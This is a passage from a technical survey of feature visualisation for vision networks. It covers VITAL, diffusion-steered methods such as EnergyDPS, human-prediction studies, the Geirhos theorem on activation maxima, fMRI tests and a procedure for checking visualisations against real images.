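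The lack of correlation between activation and recognisability, mentioned earlier, is less reassuring. If clearer images don't excite the unit more, a clear image is no better evidence of what the unit detects than an unclear one with the same activation.

It is safer to use the image to suggest an explanation and then test that explanation on real data. In the same work, they synthesised videos for a network that recognises human activities, and the frames didn't follow smoothly from one another. This could easily have been a fault of the method, so they shuffled the frames of real videos. The network's decisions barely changed, which confirmed that it made little use of frame order.

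### VITAL: matching the activations of photographs

VITAL, by Görgün and colleagues, takes its realism directly from real images rather than from a generator. It optimises an image to match the distribution of activations that a set of reference photographs produces in each channel of several layers, instead of maximising the activation.

The references for a class are 50 random photographs of it. The program records a channel's activations at every position in each photograph, sorts them from lowest to highest, and averages the sorted lists. It then compares the result with the synthetic image's activations, rank by rank.

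For example, in a channel with four positions, the average sorted list from the reference photographs might be 0, 0, 1 and 8, because the object usually excites one position strongly.

| Position | Current activation | Rank | Target | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | highest | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | third | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | second | 1 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | lowest | 0 | 0 |

The loss is the average of the last column, 4.75. Reducing it strengthens the object at position 1 and weakens the extra copy at position 3, whereas activation maximisation would strengthen both. The search sums this loss over channels and layers, adds small total variation and L2 penalties, and changes the pixels to reduce the total.

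The target depends only on the order of the activations, so the loss doesn't specify where the object should be or how its parts should fit together. This probably contributes to VITAL's difficulty with complicated arrangements. Görgün and colleagues list an ambulance and a vacuum cleaner among its failures.

For a hidden neuron, the references are the patches of photographs that excite it most. These patches may contain things irrelevant to the neuron, such as grass behind an animal's ear. Before matching, the program therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much that activation contributed to the neuron's response.

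Görgün and colleagues used several methods to make images for all the ImageNet classes. They then classified the images with both the ResNet-50 they were studying and a CLIP model that had not been used to make them. DeepInversion, an older method in the comparison, raises the class logit and also matches some statistics of real images.

| Images made for ResNet-50 | Named correctly by ResNet-50 | Named correctly by CLIP | Fréchet distance |
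|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 361 |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% | 36 |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 59 |
| Photographs | – | 69.1% | – |

The CLIP column is the most useful because the Fréchet distance favours VITAL: it compares activations inside ResNet-50, the same network whose activations VITAL directly matches. But MACO's figures are far below those the MACO paper reported. In that paper, other classifiers recognised most of the MACO images made for a ResNet, whereas here the ResNet itself recognised fewer than a third. The two teams may have used different settings or scoring, so the table is weaker evidence against MACO than it is for VITAL.

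There were two user studies. In the first, 58 people rated how well images matched a class name or a set of photographs, and also described some images in their own words. VITAL received far more high ratings than the other methods, and its descriptions were closer in meaning to the correct class. In the second, 42 people used the images to judge which photographs would excite a unit more:

| | Four class outputs | Nine hidden neurons |
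|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Fourier method | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | – |

The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for the class outputs and 126 for the hidden neurons. If those counts are right, VITAL beat MACO by three answers on the class outputs and eight on the hidden neurons. People clearly find VITAL's images easier to recognise, but its advantage in helping them predict what a unit does looks much smaller.

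VITAL doesn't settle the dispute over where the realism comes from, because its loss for a class image has no term for the class score. It reproduces the activations that photographs of the class produce in earlier layers, whether or not those activations affect the output. If most dumbbell photographs include an arm, VITAL should draw the arm even when the classifier's output doesn't depend on arms.

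For "agaric", a kind of mushroom, the ordinary VITAL class image contained the whole mushroom, but adding relevance scores left little apart from the cap and the colour of the spores. Görgün and colleagues describe a trade-off between an image that people understand and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning.

They also mixed photographs from other classes into the references. With 5, 10 and 20 such photographs, the share of images that CLIP named correctly fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. ResNet-50's accuracy stayed above 99.8% throughout. We therefore can't tell from a high score on the network under study whether the references contained the wrong photographs.

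### Steering a diffusion model with a prompt

More recent methods use diffusion models as their source of realism. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from photographs. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Many also accept a text prompt, which determines what the image shows.

*Diffexplainer* (2024) and *DEXTER* (2025) search for a prompt. As Zhou and colleagues describe them, both methods look for

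c* = argmax E[s(x)], with x drawn from p(x|c)

where c is the prompt, p(x|c) is the distribution of images the diffusion model makes from it, and s(x) is the score to maximise. DiffExplainer can use a soft prompt, a few lists of numbers that take the place of words and can change gradually. DEXTER searches for actual words, so it has to move in jumps.

Zhou and colleagues object that prompts limit the search. A class such as "candle" has a name, but a hidden unit may respond to a particular curve or mesh that no prompt describes well. The search can then find only the closest thing a prompt can express. This concern is reasonable, especially for DEXTER. A soft prompt is less restricted because it doesn't have to correspond to existing words.

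### EnergyDPS and the tilted distribution

Zhou and colleagues' own method, published in May 2026, does without a prompt. EnergyDPS steers a diffusion model with the activation of a sparse autoencoder feature. Its aim is to sample from

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where p(x) is the distribution of natural images, s(x) is the feature's activation, β sets the strength of the steering and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. They call this a tilted distribution, because it shifts probability towards images with high activations.

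Suppose there are only three kinds of image, which excite the feature by 0, 5 and 10:

| β | Activation 0 | Activation 5 | Activation 10 | Average activation | Distance from p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.55 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 32% | 43% | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% | 9.7 | 4.2 |

With β = 0, the samples are ordinary images. As β rises, the rare images that strongly excite the feature come to make up most of the samples. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) over samples from q. Among all distributions with the same average activation, the tilted one has the smallest divergence from p. If this divergence is a fair measure of realism, the tilted distribution therefore loses as little realism as possible for the activation it achieves.

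The gradient of the logarithm connects the method to earlier ones:

∂log q/∂x = ∂log p/∂x + β · ∂s/∂x

The two terms correspond to realism and activation in the survey's framework. EnergyDPS uses them as follows:

1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image that the noise hides.
3. Run this estimate through the network and the autoencoder to get s.
4. Backpropagate to find how s changes with the noisy image.
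5. Take the diffusion model's usual step to a slightly less noisy image, and add β times the gradient, scaled by a step size.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until no noise remains.

The samples follow the tilted distribution only approximately. The exact correction at each noise level depends on unknown quantities, so EnergyDPS instead uses the gradient computed from the estimated clean image. The program also turns the steering off whenever the activation passes a chosen cap, which prevents a few extreme values from dominating but departs further from the formula.

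Zhou and colleagues tested the method on DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. They used a variant of the sparse autoencoder with at most 64 active features at each position. For feature 81, which seems to respond to heart shapes, they compared 2,000 steered samples at each strength with 2,000 unsteered ones:

| | Average activation | Kernel Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.001 | 0.32 |
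| Weak steering | 6.17 | 29.7 |
| Medium steering | 10.28 | 49.5 |
| Strong steering | 16.17 | 64.7 |

The Kernel Inception Distance is similar to the Fréchet distance. It rises with the activation, as the formula predicts. Some of this increase is desirable, because a set of heart-shaped objects should differ from a random set of photographs.

The subject of the images can also change as β rises. For one feature, weakly activating samples showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, while strongly activating ones showed a tennis ball. Someone who looked only at the strongest samples would have missed the court-like images.

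### Comparing EnergyDPS with other methods

For 100 random features, Zhou and colleagues tuned each method to reach about the same activation and asked raters to score, from 1 to 4, how clearly four images shared a concept. QualiCLIP is an automatic measure of image quality.

| | QualiCLIP | Four human raters | GPT-5.4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 0.42 | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.57 |
| DiffExplainer | 0.33 | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.90 |
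| EnergyDPS | 0.58 | 2.88 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

The human column averages all four people's scores. The averages in the paper's main text (1.92, 1.95 and 2.92) match only the first three people's scores, but EnergyDPS has the highest average either way. The raters disagreed about how much better it was. One gave EnergyDPS 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave EnergyDPS 3.57 and MACO 1.02.

These scores show that the images share a visible concept, but not that it is the one the feature responds to, because the raters never saw how the feature responds to photographs. For example, when Zhou and colleagues replaced the ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on photographs of faces, the QualiCLIP score fell to 0.48 but was still higher than MACO's. Yet faces are a poor source of images for features that respond to mesh or candles. The researchers accept that a narrow model can distort the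 explanation.

Their claims about rival methods are weaker than their results for their own:

- **Prompt-based methods.** Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that prompts can work for class outputs, which is the use their own classification of methods assigns to DiffExplainer and DEXTER. But they ran the comparison only on hidden features. The evidence against DEXTER is a single feature, for which it reached an activation of 1.4 when the other methods reached about 15.
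- **MACO.** They expand the name as "Masked Augmentation-Consistency Optimization" and describe a search over pixels. The method's own paper calls it Magnitude Constrained Optimization and searches only over phases. Either the description is wrong or they tested something else.
- **VITAL.** They classify it as activation maximisation applied to tasks such as classification. Görgün and colleagues explicitly match distributions instead of maximising activations, and they also make images for hidden neurons. VITAL does still produce one optimised image at a time, so the argument about typical samples may apply to it in part. Zhou and colleagues didn't include it in their tests.
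- **Searching photographs.** They give a time of 4,252 seconds per image, against 96 for EnergyDPS. But one pass through ImageNet serves every feature, whereas four EnergyDPS images for each of 100 features would take 38,400 seconds, about nine times as long.

One of Zhou and colleagues' own experiments is also relevant to the older dispute about generators. They steered samples using both a feature and a CLIP score for a prompt about a great white shark. As the CLIP score rose, the pictures changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. They conclude that the extra objective can dominate the picture and hide what the feature responds to.

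The same reasoning applies to the diffusion model, since log p(x) is also an extra objective. If very different pictures can excite the feature equally, the image model helps determine which of them the viewer sees. Repeating the search with a different image model would help separate the model's influence from the feature's. An element that appears with both models is more likely to come from the feature, although models trained on similar photographs may share the same biases.

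## Testing whether an image describes the unit correctly

A viewer can misread a synthetic image even if everything in it comes from the unit rather than an image model. Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict how it responds to new images, so several research groups have tested whether synthetic images help people make such predictions.

### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on channels from many layers of InceptionV1. In each trial, the participant saw two photographs, one from the top of the channel's range of activations on ImageNet and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that excites the channel more. Guessing would be right half the time.

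Participants could also look at nine other images that excite the channel strongly and nine that excite it weakly. These reference images were either all photographs or all synthetic. The synthetic ones came from the method in *Feature Visualization*, which can minimise an activation as well as maximise it.

| Correct answers | Synthetic references | Photographs as references |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (10 participants) | 82% | 92% |
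| Second experiment (23 participants) | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, with a single strong reference image and no weak ones | 64% | 73% |

Without reference images, people scored close to 50%, so the synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. People were more confident with photographs and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. In the second experiment, the score for synthetic images fell by ten points while the score for photographs hardly changed, so the 82% is only a rough measure of how useful synthetic images are.

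People who knew convolutional networks well did not do significantly better than those who didn't. Scores were only slightly higher for channels chosen for their clear images than for channels picked at random. This is some evidence that published images aren't wildly unrepresentative, although the experiments were small.

The comparison may seem unfair to synthetic images, because photographs naturally resemble other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people usually want to explain how a network responds to natural images. That is a fair answer if the goal is prediction, but it is less convincing if the goal is to find what causes the response, because a participant can do well by relying on something that merely accompanies the cause.

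Suppose a unit responds only to birds, but a participant thinks it responds to branches. Branches appear in 80% of the photographs that excite the unit strongly and in 10% of those that excite it weakly. The participant picks the photograph with a branch, and guesses if both or neither have one. The expected score is

0.8 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.85

So a wrong description can score 85%, which is more than people achieved with synthetic images.

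The results also apply to one method from 2017. Newer methods may do better, as VITAL's user study suggests.

### Covering part of a photograph

A better way to tell causes from correlates is to remove part of an image and see whether the activation falls. In 2021, some of the same researchers turned this into a task for people, which they describe in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*

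The researchers took a photograph that strongly excited a channel of InceptionV1 and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square with its average colour. They tried the square in every position and kept two versions, the one that excited the channel most and the one that excited it least. Participants had to pick the version with the higher activation. For a bird detector, this would normally be the version in which the bird is still visible. Someone who thought the unit detected branches would have no reason to choose it.

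Each group of 50 online participants saw a different kind of reference image:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Synthetic images | 67% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

People did better than chance even without reference images, probably because units often respond to the main object. Synthetic images raised scores by seven points, but that was only four points higher than the score of about 63% people would have got by always choosing the version with the main object uncovered. Two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the other participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores.

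Synthetic images did not beat photographs here, as they should have if synthesis isolates causes, as *Feature Visualization* argues, and people can make use of this. But photographs also no longer had the advantage they had when people chose between two photographs. Part of that advantage may have come from backgrounds and other correlates, which help little when both versions show the same scene. Or the covering task may have been too hard to reveal a modest difference. In some trials the two versions produced similar activations, and people did better when the activations differed more.

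The square also covers about 16% of a 224 × 224 image, so it can hide both a bird and much of its branch. People in the experiment couldn't predict the effect of these changes any better with synthetic images than with photographs, but this doesn't mean that synthetic images fail to isolate causes.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the two-photograph choice test to 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

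People scored about 80% for every network when they had photographs as references, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Synthetic images were less helpful. Adversarial training substantially improved the score for a ResNet-50's synthetic images, which is consistent with robust networks producing clearer pictures, but photographs were still much better.

The researchers then made the task slightly harder for two ResNets by taking the test photographs from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, rather than using the most extreme ones in the collection. A photograph at this level still excites the unit more than 99% of the others do. The references stayed the same. People's scores fell sharply with photographs as references, and almost to chance with synthetic images.

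People had probably learned to recognise only the very strongest examples. These less extreme photographs may instead have excited the units for a different reason, which would have made the references irrelevant. But Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This makes a completely different cause less likely, though it doesn't rule one out. A good score on extreme photographs therefore doesn't show that someone can predict a unit's everyday behaviour. The researchers who studied the curve detectors avoided this problem by looking at photographs from the whole range of activations.

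Some of the success in these tests also comes from elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test on two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. These carry little or no information about what excites the unit, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because they could still reject the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references.

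In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for the transformer, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses. But a network with a higher baseline has less room to improve. ResNet-50 gained 23 of a possible 40 points (58%) and the transformer 26.4 of a possible 46.4 (57%), so by this measure they are about equal. The control is still a good reason not to rank networks by their raw scores.

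### Pointing to a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants could not solve by rejecting a wrong photograph. Participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly excited a sparse autoencoder feature, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph the feature was active. In one task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. In the other, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

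The study compared six vision transformers. Two had learned from labelled photographs, and the other four were general-purpose models trained on captions or without labels:

| Network | Training | Clicking score | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labels | 86 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | No labels | 79.6 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 3.38 |
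| DINOv2 | No labels | 71 | 3.68 |

A score of 50 means that the click landed on a spot with average activation. All four general-purpose models scored lower than ViT-B, the labelled network of similar size, and performance on other tasks didn't predict the scores. This agrees with the 2023 finding that more capable networks aren't automatically easier to interpret. Scores tended to be higher when activity was confined to a small part of the image.

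People were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so feeling that you understand a picture is poor evidence that you understand the unit. Because everyone saw the synthetic image, the photographs and the heatmaps together, the study can't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

### Comparing activations inside the network

People might fail to use a good image, so checking how the network processes it is also useful. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) did this with class images for InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They reasoned that a good image of a cat should activate many of the same neurons as photographs of cats, in the middle layers as well as at the output.

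The check works as follows:

1. Pick ten ImageNet classes at random and synthesise ten images for each.
2. Run these images and photographs of the same classes through the network, and record the activations in every layer. Leave out any image the network misclassifies.
3. For each layer, compare pairs of images using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if the neurons have the same order from least to most active in both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.
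4. Average the correlation over pairs of photographs from the same class (r_same), pairs of photographs from different classes (r_diff), and pairs made up of a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class (r_syn).
5. Put the result on a common scale:

similarity = (r_syn − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

The similarity is 1 if the synthetic image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. If the three averages were 0.40, 0.20 and 0.22, the similarity would be 0.02/0.20 = 0.1.

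The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of InceptionV1's layers, where a synthetic image of a cat produced activations no more like those from a photo of a cat than a photo of a pizza did. The similarity rose in the last third.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthetic images don't explain how networks process natural ones. They accept that early layers could process the two kinds of image differently for harmless reasons, such as the synthetic image having a different texture. They are concerned that the difference continues into layers that respond to complex patterns and parts of objects.

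This result is a serious reason for caution about class images, but the conclusion is broader than the evidence. The experiment covered one method on the outputs of one network, so the result may not apply to hidden units such as the curve detectors.

The comparison also treats neurons at different positions separately. If a class image has several scattered cats, the right channels may be active in the wrong places, and the correlation will be low. Photographs are less affected because people tend to put the subject near the middle. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images would show how much of the mismatch comes from layout.

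Geirhos and colleagues point out that passing the check wouldn't prove an image is faithful either. VITAL's images, for example, would probably do well simply because the method matches them to the activations of photographs.

### Networks altered to mislead

In the same work, Geirhos and colleagues call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's image without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They altered networks to show that activation maximisation fails this test.

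Researchers altered an InceptionV1 so that the images synthesised for its outputs showed pictures they had chosen, unrelated to the classes. The network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made the synthesised images nearly identical for all 512 units of one layer, with no change in accuracy.

Someone can manipulate the synthetic images because the search produces images unlike any photograph, and a network can behave differently on those than on photographs. Researchers have done this in different ways, and some have manipulated the dataset examples instead. Looking at both kinds of image therefore doesn't rule out deliberate deception.

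An outside auditor shouldn't rely on these images if the network comes from a company that might have tampered with it to hide something. Researchers who trained the network themselves needn't worry about such tampering, but ordinary training could still produce units that respond differently to synthetic images than to photographs.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a result that doesn't depend on tampering. They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, made up of d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. Suppose a perfect search gives the viewer four things:

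- x_max, an image with the highest possible activation
- x_min, an image with the lowest
- f_max and f_min, the activations of these two images

The viewer can use any rule to turn this information into a prediction for every other image. One simple rule is always to predict the value halfway between f_min and f_max. This is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem states that no rule can guarantee a smaller largest error. For any rule and any unit f, there is another unit f′ with the same four values, and the rule's largest error on f′ is at least this big.

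A one-dimensional example shows why. Let x = 0 be a grey image, let x = 1 be the finished synthetic image, and let the values in between be blends of the two. Two units could respond like this:

| Blend x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For both units, the grey image gives the lowest activation and the synthetic image gives the highest. At x = 0.5, unit A has an activation of 0 because it needs an almost complete pattern, while unit B has an activation of 1 because it responds as strongly to a half-faded pattern as to a complete one. The viewer therefore can't tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum, and making the same prediction for both units gives an error of at least 0.5 for one of them.

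### The theorem's assumptions

The result holds for functions in general, for neural networks, and for functions made of straight pieces like those in the table. It also holds for functions that only ever rise, or only ever fall, as the inputs increase. Knowing more about the unit sometimes helps:

- If the function is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, the guaranteed error falls from at least half the range to at least a quarter. The viewer still can't reliably tell which end of the range an activation is closer to.
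- If the viewer knows that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes, some prediction may be possible.
- If the function is constant, or is a straight line with a single input, the four values determine it completely.

Even when a unit computes only a weighted sum of several inputs, the images that give its highest and lowest scores may not determine its weights. Suppose one unit has weights 1 and 3 for two pixels, and another has weights 2 and 2. If the pixels must lie between 0 and 1, both units have their highest score, 4, at (1, 1) and their lowest, 0, at (0, 0). But on the patch (1, 0), the first scores 1 and the second scores 2.

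If the search instead limits the patch's length to 1, as in the edge-filter example, the best patches are about (0.32, 0.95) and (0.71, 0.71), so the difference is visible. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation can help in this way for a weighted sum, but this is not guaranteed for a deep network.

The theorem is less damaging in practice than it may sound, because it concerns the worst case in three respects. It measures error as the largest over all possible images, including static that nobody would show the network, so a viewer could be nearly right about every photograph and still have a large error on other images. It also assumes that the viewer knows nothing about the unit beyond the four values and the general type of function. Finally, when it covers trained networks, it allows any training data, so the misleading unit f′ may come from data that look nothing like ImageNet.

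The theorem doesn't contradict the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured, because it only rules out a guarantee that people will be right about a unit. They can still be right about particular units in a particular network. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often training on real photographs produces units that mislead people.

The nine photographs that most excite a unit have the same limitation, because two units can share all nine and respond differently to other images. Measuring activations on those other images helps tell the units apart. In the example above, one measurement at x = 0.5 is enough to distinguish unit A from unit B.

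Units that behave more like weighted sums should be easier to predict from the images that maximise them, and Geirhos and colleagues found some preliminary evidence for this. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started searches from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next, which for a weighted sum would be not at all. People were somewhat better at predicting units whose gradient turned less in the first few steps, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relationship was weaker over all 512 steps, so this measure isn't yet a dependable way to choose which images to trust.

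### Tests on brains

When researchers apply activation maximisation to an artificial network, they know the image excites the unit because the search measures the activation at every step. For a brain cell, they have to test the image's effect separately. They usually build a network that predicts the cell's response, search for an image that maximises the prediction, and then show that image to the animal or person.

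In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) describe earlier work by Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), who used one layer of an artificial network to predict responses in V4, a visual area of the macaque brain. The images that Bashivan and colleagues synthesised did drive the responses that electrodes recorded there.

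Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) used the responses of neurons in living brains to guide the search. Since no one can backpropagate through a living brain, they used an evolutionary algorithm, as in the work on fooling images, with a generator network to produce the pictures. This approach doesn't need a model to predict the cell's response, so it avoids the errors a bad model would introduce, but it requires a great many measurements.

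Shinkle and Lescroart applied the first approach to people, using functional MRI. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels, each of which contains a very large number of neurons. Their procedure was:

1. Take recordings of people's brain responses to a large set of movie clips.
2. Run the frames through Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1. Shrink the activations of each layer to about 5,000 numbers and join them into one list φ(x) of about 78,000.
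3. For each voxel, find weights w that predict its response y, by minimising Σ (y − w · φ(x))² + λ‖w‖². The second term keeps the weights small.
4. Search for the image that maximises w · φ(x), using Fourier space and random transformations for 2,500 steps.
5. To target a whole brain region, average the predictions for its voxels and run the search on the average.

The target w · φ(x) is a direction, like those described earlier, except that it combines many layers.

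Images for single voxels agreed well with what neuroscientists already knew. Images for voxels in V2, an early visual area, had high-contrast patches in the part of the visual field that the voxel responds to. Those for face areas had eyes and mouths, and those for scene areas had buildings and streets. Images for some voxels outside the established areas looked like upright bodies. Shinkle and Lescroart present the idea that these voxels respond to upright bodies as a hypothesis to test, since the images are their only evidence for it.

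They then showed images made for five regions to two people in the scanner. In each person, four of the five regions responded more strongly to their own images than to those made for other regions. The difference was significant in the first person's face, body and scene regions, but only in the second person's face region. Ten tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce an average of 0.5 significant results by chance, well below the four found.

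They also synthesised images from the average predictions for four people and showed them to four others. The images for the face region, the body region and V3, another early visual area, again produced significantly stronger responses in their targets. The images therefore reflect something common to people's brains rather than quirks of the first group's recordings.

These results show that an image found with a model can have the predicted effect in the system the model describes. They don't show that a synthetic image excites the face region more than a good photograph of a face, because the comparison was with images made for other regions. They also don't identify which part of the image causes the effect. To find that out, an experimenter would have to change the image and measure again, as researchers did with the drawings for the curve detectors.

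### A checking procedure

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to explore what a unit might do, but not to confirm it. The following procedure treats the image as a source of ideas and tests them on other images:

1. Run the search from several random starts, and repeat it with different constraints or a different image model. Note which elements appear every time.
2. Compare the activation of each synthetic image with the highest activations of photographs. If it is far higher, stop a new search at the natural level and see whether the picture still shows the same thing.
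3. Look at photographs from the whole range of activations, such as the strongest, the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles, the middle and the weakest.
4. Write down a description of what excites the unit, along with at least one alternative that fits the images so far.
5. Collect new images for which the descriptions predict different responses. Include edited photographs or drawings that change one thing at a time.
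6. Write down the predictions before running the images through the network.
7. If the predictions fail, revise the description and test it on images that played no part in the revision.

Random sampling is inefficient for the third step because few photographs activate the unit strongly. A better method is importance sampling, which shows strongly activating photographs more often and then weights the results to correct for this. If the strongest 1% of photographs make up half the sample, each of them gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 in the average, and each of the others gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted average estimates how well the description works on ordinary photographs, while the researcher still sees plenty of strong examples.

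*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that importance sampling cut the cost of labelling by a factor of about 30, and that a better way of combining several people's ratings cut it by another factor of about five. Together they reduced the estimated cost of a large study from $108,000 to $720.

The choice of test images matters more than their number. Suppose the synthetic image shows orange and black stripes. The unit might respond to orange stripes, to stripes of any colour, or to tigers:

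| New image | "Orange stripes" | "Any stripes" | "Tigers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | High | High | High |
| Zebra | Low | High | Low |
| Orange striped cloth | High | High | Low |
| Tiger with its stripes painted out | Low | Low | High |

A hundred photographs of tigers would fit all three descriptions, but the zebra and the cloth together are enough to tell the descriptions apart. Several examples of both the zebra and the cloth are better, because a single zebra photograph might excite the unit for some other reason.

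Comparing the number of correct predictions with the number expected from guessing is also useful. If someone has to choose the stronger image in 20 pairs, guessing gives 15 or more correct answers only about 2% of the time. But 15 correct answers aren't enough to support a description if the alternative description does equally well. In the earlier example, "branch" would be right 85% of the time for a unit that responds only to birds, and testing a photograph of a bird with no branch would reveal the mistake.
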